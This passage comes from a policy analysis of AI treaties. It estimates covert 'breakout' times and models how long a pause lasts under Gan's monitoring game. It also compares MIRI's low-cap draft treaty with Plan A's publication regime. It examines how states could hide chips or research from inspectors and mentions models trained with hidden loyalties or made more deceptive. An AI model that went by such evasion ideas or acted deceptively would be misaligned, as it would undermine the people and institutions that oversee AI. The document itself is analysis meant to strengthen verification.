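The formula covers only one training run. The state also has to prepare data and test its methods beforehand, and turn the raw model into a useful one afterwards. If this other work takes 120 days whatever the methods, the threefold errors in efficiency give a breakout time of 216 to 988 days instead of 96 to 868. The longer estimate is then 4.6 times the shorter one instead of nine times, so efficiency matters somewhat less. But a state could do much of the preparation legally before it decides to break the treaty, in which case the extra days would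 not protect anybody.

C may also be too low if analysts count only pretraining. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now use significant compute for synthetic data, distillation, reward models and reasoning training, and regulators' totals often omit this compute.

**Time for experiments.** OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its research compute in 2024. If a covert project had to repeat all of that research at the same ratio, it would need about 3,000 days instead of 289. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows for such research in its estimate. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks a state that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage, which is a much more ambitious goal than one run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

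A project that already has the methods can skip most of these experiments, and some methods take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the compute needed to find FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a Transformer, at 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could perform that many operations in 18 days.

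AI agents can write the code for experiments, but running the experiments still requires chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly for this reason. A covert project with good coding agents and few chips would have the same bottleneck, probably to a greater degree.

The formula assumes that the state trains its model from scratch, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several alternatives. A developer can distil a stronger model or reuse an existing one, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. If a state already had a legal model close to the prohibited capability, and 1% of C were enough to close the gap, the hidden chips would need under three days. A developer can also make a finished model more capable without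 further training by letting it reason for longer. An estimate of breakout time therefore has to start from the best model available to the state.

A more efficient method lets a state reach the prohibited capability with a smaller run, but some methods help less in smaller runs. Suppose a method is three times as efficient as the reference at 10²⁷ FLOP, and its advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.3 for every tenfold cut in compute, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for total efficiency gains. The state would then need a run of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in which the method is only 2.2 times as efficient. That run would take 129 days, instead of the 96 it would take if the method stayed three times as efficient. Many refinements help about equally at every size, so this correction will often be too large.

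The combined range of 87 to 960 days is correct only if errors in the chip count and the efficiency estimate are independent, which is doubtful. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. If they are right, a state with more hidden chips than expected has probably also run more experiments and found better methods. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the combined factor rises from 3.3 to 3.9 and the range becomes 73 to 1,140 days. With a perfect correlation, the factor is 4.6.

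Errors in the chip count and the efficiency estimate can also offset each other. If a state secretly used extra chips to train a model that analysts have studied, the analysts will underestimate the state's chips and overestimate its efficiency. In the best case, where the two errors are perfectly negatively correlated, the combined factor falls to 2.1. This helps only if the state's breakout run would use the same chips and methods as that model.

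To estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2025, Epoch AI divided the year into three periods. Treating their errors as independent would have made the year's total look more certain than it was, so Epoch added an error shared by all three. An estimate of breakout time needs a shared error too, but nobody has measured how strongly errors in chip counts correlate with errors in efficiency estimates.

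### Gan's model of a pause

In practice, a state that breaks a treaty would resume a whole research programme rather than a single run, and would copy what it could from the other side. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), where he studies how long two rival countries could keep up a voluntary pause in AI development. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026). The model is meant to test agreements such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China.

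One country leads and the other follows six months behind. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for a model that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower advances in two ways:

**follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)**

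The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. The constant δ is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. Own research has three parts:

**own research = a × e^(γt) × φ**

Here a is the follower's initial research speed and γ is the monthly growth of its research capacity. The factor φ accounts for the help AI models give researchers, and rises tenfold between 0 and 1 on the capability scale.

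Gan chose a and δ so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This makes δ 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because diffusion fades as the gap closes. The last stretch depends on the follower's own research, which advances at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

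Now both countries pause. They stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the capability gap stays the same. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips continues to double every six months, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. If the follower cheats later in the pause, it can close the same gap faster because it has more chips.

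| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Time to catch up with the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

After two years of perfect compliance, the leader has less than half as much time to respond, even though neither country's models have changed. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

### When monitoring costs too much

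To find out when the pause stops being worthwhile, Gan models it as a game in which each country can comply or secretly advance. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the country that complied gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0, the same as if both had raced.

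Let m be the rate at which monitoring exposes a cheater, in findings per month, and w the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For cheating to be no better than compliance, m has to be at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart immediately, w is the follower's catch-up time, and it falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

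Monitoring could still deter cheating in month 24. It would cost each country 1.8, however, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing.

The physical part of the model explains why the window shrinks, but the date of month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date is month 10.9. If the countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

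At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has a 32% chance of being caught in time. With these payoffs, that is enough to deter cheating, but a government that feared catastrophe from a single successful violation would want a much higher chance of catching it.

Gan points out that overtaking a paused leader might not be decisive. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause gets ahead for a while, but then has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

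In the model, the follower also resumes its entire national programme in secret. Under a treaty that kept most chips in monitored data centres, a cheater would have far fewer chips to use secretly. With a tenth of the compute, its own research would run at about a third of the assumed speed, and breakout time would exceed the 36-month pause. This calculation is an inference from Gan's equations, as is everything in the next part about efficiency.

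### Where efficiency enters Gan's model

Gan's model has no separate term for algorithmic efficiency. The closest equivalent is *a*, the follower's own research speed, which depends on both how many chips it has and how well it uses them. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. This figure could be low either because the follower has few chips or because its methods are poor.

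If the follower's methods are three times as efficient as the leader thinks, the effect in the model is the same as having three times as many chips. A stock that doubles every six months triples in 9.5 months, so breakout would come 9.5 months sooner than the leader estimates. This calculation holds the capability gap and δ fixed.

| Follower's efficiency compared with the leader's estimate | Own research compared with the estimate | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
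|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.58 times | 28.4 |
| As estimated | 1 | 18.9 |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 9.4 |
| 9 times | 3 times | Never |

Tripling the follower's efficiency cuts its catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to about 9.3. In the formula for a single run, the same change would cut the time to a third. The effect is much smaller here because research speeds up only with the square root of compute, and most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion. But the agreement fails once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, so this small loss at the start halves how long the agreement lasts.

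Holding diffusion (δ) fixed may exaggerate the effect. Leaders can see how fast a rival's models improve, so if they have underestimated the rival's own research, they have probably overestimated how much it copies. Gan tests this by raising the follower's own research and lowering diffusion so that its initial speed stays the same. Cooperation then ends in month 8.0 if own research is about twice the original level, and in month 2.5 if it is about three times that level. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6.0 months, so no agreement would be worthwhile even at the start.

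All these followers would look the same from outside when the pause began, because each would be six months behind the leader and improving at the same rate. They would differ only in how much of their progress depended on the leader. The accusations that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled American models are partly about this dependence, and none of the public evidence settles how large it is.

The constant δ also depends on training methods, because they are part of what spreads from the leader to the follower. Halving δ lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so a leader that overestimates diffusion will think it has less time than it does. Gan treats tighter security for algorithms as one way to lower δ, but much of the relevant knowledge may have spread before a pause begins.

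An error in γ, the growth rate of research capacity, matters more the longer the pause lasts. Gan derives γ from the growth of the chip stock, which is fourfold a year. If a treaty froze that stock, research capacity would stop growing unless the follower secretly improved its methods. A fourfold yearly gain in efficiency would increase research capacity as fast as Gan's chip growth does, and fourfold is near the lower end of the published rates of progress. If chips and methods both improved fourfold a year, effective research compute would double every three months. Gan ran the model with chips doubling that fast, and cooperation ended in month 10.9.

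A leader that underestimated the follower's efficiency would also monitor too little. In month 12, it would expect a window of 8.61 months and choose a monitoring rate of 0.0445 findings a month, which should be just enough to deter cheating. If the follower was in fact three times as efficient, the real window would be about 6.3 months. The chance of catching cheating in time would be 24% instead of 32%, and cheating would have an expected payoff of about 2.66, compared with 2.5 for compliance. The leader could not solve this by monitoring for the worst case, because deterring cheating with a window of 6.3 months would reduce each country's payoff by about 1.64, more than the 1.5 that either gains from the agreement.

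## The MIRI draft treaty, with low caps and limits on research

A government that cannot measure a rival's training efficiency can ask for limits so low that even a large error in its estimate would leave time to respond. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI proposed such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Their draft treaty would also restrict research on better training methods.

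### Who would run the agreement and what it would limit

The United States and China would sign first, and other states would join later. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and test models, and either government could veto its decisions.

| Limit | Level | Rule above that level |
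|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors can follow the run |
| Post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Cluster size | 16 H100e | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it found worrying capabilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

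The approved list might make states somewhat less reluctant to show their code, since both governments would already know the techniques on it. But a company with a secret method would have to reveal it before using it in a monitored run.

The counting rule treats an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8 bits is not allowed any more operations.

States would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100e, move it to a declared facility and register the location, type and number of its chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them.

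These numbers are meant to be revised. The technical body would test models from monitored runs to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. If waiting would be dangerous, its Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. A government with a secret lead in training efficiency would have a reason to block a lower cap.

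### Low caps as a margin for unknown efficiency

Suppose a dangerous model would take C operations to train with the reference methods. A state that obeys the cap can train it only if its methods are more efficient than the reference by at least this factor:

**safety margin = C / cap**

Inspectors then only need to be confident that the state's efficiency is below the margin, not to estimate it precisely. The table shows how long the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would provide protection if nobody lowered it and methods kept improving.

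| C, with the reference methods | Safety margin | Time to use it up at threefold yearly progress | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A state whose methods are secretly three times as efficient as the reference uses up one year of this time if efficiency triples each year, or about seven months if it grows sixfold each year. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same state could train a model with a C of 10²⁷ on the first day.

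Nobody knows C, and the drafters give this as a reason to set the cap low. They set it slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they estimate at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They thought models trained with that much compute were safe with 2025 algorithms, and they also wanted a buffer against algorithmic progress.

Some of that buffer has probably gone already. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the same thresholds. If methods improved threefold in the year after the draft appeared, a run at the cap can now achieve what previously took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the run the drafters wanted to stay below. Anthropic's disclosure also indicates that most of its 2026 models exceed the cap by less than a factor of 100.

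A cluster at the treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, a fifth of the prohibited amount. Gains in training efficiency would make up this fivefold difference in about 1.5 years if efficiency triples annually, or 0.9 years if it improves sixfold. From then on, a year of work on an unmonitored cluster could produce a model that would have needed a prohibited run when the treaty began.

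The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The chips would therefore perform half the prohibited amount of compute each year, instead of a fifth. Gains in training efficiency would make up the remaining factor of two in less than eight months if efficiency tripled each year, and in less than five months if it rose sixfold.

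The technical body could respond by lowering the cluster limit every year, but the drafters think finding clusters may become quite difficult below 100 chips. The treaty text sets a deadline of 120 days, but an appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. If methods improved threefold a year, 16 chips at the end of those two years would do the work that took 144 at the start.

Lowering the limit would eventually make it cover ordinary computers. MIRI's summary puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. With threefold annual progress in training efficiency, the limit would have to fall to the level of a single PC within 3.5 to 4.6 years, or within 2.2 to 2.8 years with sixfold progress. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

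### Why the draft restricts research

Low caps therefore gain a few years if training efficiency improves at the published rates, which range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The halt is meant to last much longer, so the draft treaty also limits research to slow that improvement.

The MIRI researchers also worry about sudden jumps in training efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. Steady progress would give the technical body time to adjust the thresholds, but a jump of that size might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and then limits on AI chips would not help much.

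The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training outside monitored facilities and on designing or manufacturing more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that is banned. States could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

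That boundary will be hard to draw, because a better optimiser helps both medical and general models. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Plan A would publish advances instead of banning them.

### How many innovations a compute cap would have stopped

If researchers needed large clusters to improve their methods, a limit on chips would slow algorithmic progress without a separate ban on research. Barnett tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, published four months before the draft.

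Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in the same families. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the hardware. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours.

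Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers don't have to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, although only for short tests.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would capping hardware at 8 H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

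Barnett did not measure how much each innovation helped, so half the innovations may not account for half the progress. If they did, and methods improved half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the delay would be useful but far short of decades. The fivefold gap between a year's work on 16 H100s and the prohibited amount would last 2.9 years instead of 1.5 at the threefold rate, and 1.8 instead of 0.9 at the sixfold rate.

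The study probably makes caps look too weak in one respect, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests that show whether a method works at large scale. The real research therefore used more compute than Barnett could count. The study probably also makes caps look too strong in another respect, because researchers under a cap would plan their experiments more carefully, run their chips for longer and look for methods that suit small machines. It covers only pretraining and only two families of open models.

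Caps may matter more in future. Among innovations whose resource use can be measured, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5 times a year and the hardware about 2.1 times. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The draft's cap would not stop all such work, because it applies to each training run and a research project may consist of many. But a cluster that large would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could see what it was being used for.

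In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, namely continued algorithmic progress, the arrival of new AI paradigms, and three that involve the creation or release of dangerous models. A failure of research restrictions is rated one grade better, as difficult to reverse, but the methods researchers discovered during the failure would still be known. Barnett expects no clear warning before the point of no return and therefore advises governments to act early.

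### How reliably inspectors could verify the research limits

Inspectors can track chips through serial numbers and electricity bills, but to monitor research they mostly have to keep track of people. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They counted 2,708 contributors in reports on six companies' models and allowed for companies that publish fewer details, such as Anthropic and xAI. The group that frontier development depends on probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget.

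Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas, and the technical body would monitor where they work. This is in effect a register of researchers. It should be fairly reliable for the few thousand people whose names are already known, and would make it hard for a government to recruit many of them unnoticed. It would be much less reliable for newcomers, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical training. A state running a secret programme could also give its researchers false jobs on paper.

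American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This supervision makes interviews weak against a state project, because a researcher is unlikely to report secret work in front of an official from the same government. Interviews would work better against a company that was breaking the rules without its government's help, or for finding contradictions between many people's accounts.

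The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. This is probably the most reliable of the methods for known laboratories, because an auditor who is there every day would learn a lot about the organisation. Auditors would learn very little about other organisations, so the method does not help with unknown laboratories.

Whistleblowers could expose a hidden project that the other methods miss. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that forbid reporting a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The hope is that people on a secret project would fear superintelligence and want to report it. The chance of exposure depends on how many people work on the project and how likely each is to report it. If each of 150 researchers has a 1% chance of reporting the project each year, and they decide independently,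 the chance that at least one does so is 78%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 14%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the chance of any one participant exposing a secret project can be very low. *Restricting dangerous research*, a 2025 review of earlier bans that Scher helped to guide, describes how the Soviet Union secretly continued the programme for two decades after signing the treaty that prohibited it, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. That treaty had no verification system, so the MIRI draft should be better at detecting violations, but an algorithms project would be easier to hide because it would need far fewer people and no specialised laboratories.

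Intelligence agencies would do much of the remaining detection. The drafters think a determined agency would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a project exploring a different kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. Intelligence is therefore fairly reliable for large projects, which a chip count is also most likely to reveal, and unreliable for small ones.

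A government that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but the rule is still a serious weakness because these are the two states that most need to check each other.

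Together, these methods could probably prevent open research at companies and universities, which has produced most of the published progress. They would be much less likely to detect a small state project, where a hidden efficiency gain would be most dangerous.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

MIRI acknowledges that its plan has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. This will not persuade readers who think the risk is much smaller, or that less drastic measures would reduce it nearly as well. MIRI also accepts that governments are not ready to sign. In its summary, it argues that political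 will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis, and proposes starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whose author wants governments to be able to restrain AI, warns that international restraint could concentrate power and give ground to authoritarian states. The treaty's drafters agree that a government could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared control as safeguards.

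The same essay warns of an "overhang", a build-up of unused progress that society has to absorb all at once. A research ban would limit the build-up of new methods. But the draft lets chip production continue, so a state that left the treaty might have far more hardware than when it joined. To reduce this risk, the Executive Council could cap annual production, and a state that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period.

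**Scientific freedom.** The drafters say that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they want this one to be as narrow as possible. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. They note that courts have not settled whether the law is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

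Attempts to control cryptography are a less encouraging precedent. The US government classed encryption software as a munition, and campaigners responded by printing algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1996 a federal district court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. *Restricting dangerous research* predicts that American courts would treat a ban on publishing AI algorithms similarly, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Nuclear secrets were also easier to protect than AI research would be, because officials could recognise dangerous data and a bomb still required rare materials. AI researchers change employers often, and the same idea can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use.

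*Why a research ban*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private. It argues that a ban would still slow progress a great deal, because most people avoid serious crimes. This is plausible for researchers who need salaries, colleagues and large experiments. The drafters would begin with funding and publication for much the same reason. A ban on funding would probably also be easier to defend in an American court than a ban on speech.

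**Secret state research.** Laws deter citizens more than they deter the government that enforces them. *The Closing Window* points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified programmes, which causes distrust even if there is nothing to find. The draft partly accommodates secrecy by allowing more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive data centres. Otherwise the drafters rely on each side's spies and on deterrence. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities, but this threat is of little use against a project nobody has found. The drafters accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a suspected secret project against that of abandoning the agreement.

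**AI systems that do research.** All the methods for verifying research assume human researchers. The drafters wrote that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, so inspectors could focus on stopping new training and let existing models run. That assumption is now much weaker. METR guessed in its assessment of Anthropic that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the company's recent speed-up.

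*The Closing Window* expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. AI agents would not appear on a register of researchers, and inspectors could not interview them in the hope that one would defect. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too, either by looking for prohibited tasks or by confirming that chips run only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor much smaller clusters, since a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few. The treaty's drafters propose halting development before such models exist, because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. In 2025 they wrote that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

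## Plan A and the proposal to publish AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, proposes nearly the opposite of the MIRI draft's research ban. Under its Plan A, companies would keep developing AI in supervised data centres but would have to publish almost all of their research, so that no official project could hold a secret lead in methods.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the deal and predicts that the later events would follow if governments took its advice.

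### Where the chips would go

The two governments would take joint control of chip production and use customer records to trace the chips already sold. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group forecasts that a determined effort by the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI, an outside organization, has so far traced about 78% of frontier chips to an owner.

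The chips would move to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could enter. Alexander thinks the monitoring devices for these sites would take one or two years to develop. Some sites would only run approved models for customers. Others would handle training and experiments, and only these would have to publish their research.

At a research site, a company's code, its prompts and the written reasoning of its AI systems would go into a database, and anyone could request material from it. Model weights, some datasets and some training settings would stay in a second database that no human could read. Members of the public could buy computing time at the site, experiment on half-trained models and watch the loss fall during a run.

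To protect the weights, the group would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that leaves. Alexander says that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but that can only be true of enormous models. Sending DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would take about eight days using the whole connection. A model of that size would be protected mainly by the public copy, which anyone could examine.

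### What publication does to an estimate of efficiency

In the earlier example, state B trains three times as efficiently as state A. Under Plan A, A's engineers could read and adopt B's methods, which would shrink the gap to whatever B's unpublished data and settings contribute. Auditors would also know the compute behind every official model, and anybody could test the model, whereas outsiders could test Claude but did not know its compute. From the compute and the test results, auditors could calculate an official project's efficiency even if its training data stayed secret.

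A covert project would publish nothing, but its opponents would know which published methods it could use. They would have to guess only how well it used them and what it had discovered itself.

In the earlier calculation of breakout time, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 hidden chips took between 87 and 960 days, with efficiency known only within a factor of 3. If publication cut the error in efficiency to a factor of 1.5, the range would narrow to 154–543 days. The chance that the run finishes within the 180 days that the other parties need to respond would fall from 26% to 11%.

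But the covert project would also get the published methods. If those methods make the project 25% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, the chance returns to 26%, and if they double its efficiency, the chance is 72%. Governments would know more accurately how much time they had, but publication would probably also shorten that time.

### Four transparency regimes

The group compares total research transparency, its own preference, with three alternatives.

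Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. Redacted reports could leave the site, and so could the researchers, who would remember what they had learned. Under algorithmic security, neither researchers nor auditors could leave or send messages out, so their governments would have to trust the auditors' judgement almost completely. The fourth option is to ban large-scale AI research and development, much as MIRI proposes.

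The group's guesses about leaks are very rough, and it would like security experts to replace them. The last two columns of the table are illustrative and assume that official methods become ten times as efficient. They apply the leaked share on a logarithmic scale, so a 50% leak of a tenfold gain would be a 3.2-fold gain.

| Regime | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Covert project's gain in efficiency | Time for the 289-day run |
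|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7× | 62 days |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0× | 98 days |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4× | 209 days |
| Ban on large-scale research | Little new to leak | – | – |

Only two thirds of the progress leaks even under total transparency, because part of it consists of large datasets that never leave the site. Some progress also leaks from a sealed site, because a good algorithm is often short enough to memorise.

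In this illustration, a covert project is 3.4 times as efficient under the most open regime as under the most closed one, a gain equal to about 13 months of progress at the threefold yearly rate. The group accepts this gain because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. If the research stays secret, the only experts who can advise a regulator on whether a model is safe work for the companies that want to release it, whereas publishing it lets academics and rival companies look for mistakes.

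The group also expects publication to protect against abuses of power, because a company or government that trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave a record that others could follow.

Plan A concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. It also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose publishing research. A state in B's position would give up a threefold advantage. China might find the proposal easier to accept. Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), cites the commentator Yishan, who thinks Beijing would agree to equality with the United States but never to permanent inferiority. Sharing methods would remove one source of inequality. The number of chips would remain another, but the two sides can at least count chips and bargain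 over them.

### Why the plan relies on compute

The group's main defence against leaks is to have regulators slow algorithmic research, so that there are fewer new methods to leak. Regulators would let companies improve their models mostly by using more chips. A covert project can copy a published algorithm at once, but it gains nothing from a rival's new supervised data centre.

Openness helps a covert project much less when progress is slower. If official methods only doubled in efficiency, instead of improving tenfold, a 67% leak would make the covert project 1.6 times as efficient and a 14% leak 1.1 times. The run would take 182 days with the larger leak and 262 with the smaller, a far smaller difference than between the 62 and 209 days under tenfold improvement.

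Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks, software designed around particular hardware, and methods that work only in very large runs. Methods that need large runs may offer little protection, though. Sixteen H100s are enough for most of the large-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, and the covert projects the group worries about have hundreds of thousands of chips.

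Publication alone might slow research, because a company that has to share a discovery earns less from it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a critic answered that being first would still be profitable. Another participant cited a podcast's argument that open publication attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, reportedly found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

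A commenter in the same discussion doubted that regulators could do this. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter and that the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. By the time the American regulator has raised this with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the idea. A month later, evidence emerges that it may make models more deceptive, but everyone is already using it. The commenter expects regulation to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most and trusts governments far more to control chips and factories.

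A twofold slowdown would not be enough for Plan A. If training efficiency would otherwise triple every year, and regulation halved that rate on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would still grow 1.7-fold a year. Official methods would become about 240 times as efficient in ten years. If 67% of that progress leaked, measured on the same scale, a covert project's methods would become about 40 times as efficient. The plan needs regulators who can recognise a new method as it appears and hold it back in dozens of companies at once.

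Some people who worked on the scenario would take the opposite approach. One of them, from the organisation Lightcone, would have governments restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. An author replied that this is one of about five plans that can compete with the published one.

### How large a covert project might be

The group has given two figures for the size of a covert Chinese project, about 500,000 H100e and about 1.5 million. The larger is its median estimate of what China could gather by the start of the deal if China began diverting chips a year earlier and the United States carried out its own policies competently. The 80% range for that estimate is 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. One author has said that the estimate does not yet allow for detection. The group assumes the smaller figure in a branch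 of the story where a covert project goes ahead, so it is probably the size of a project small enough to avoid being found.

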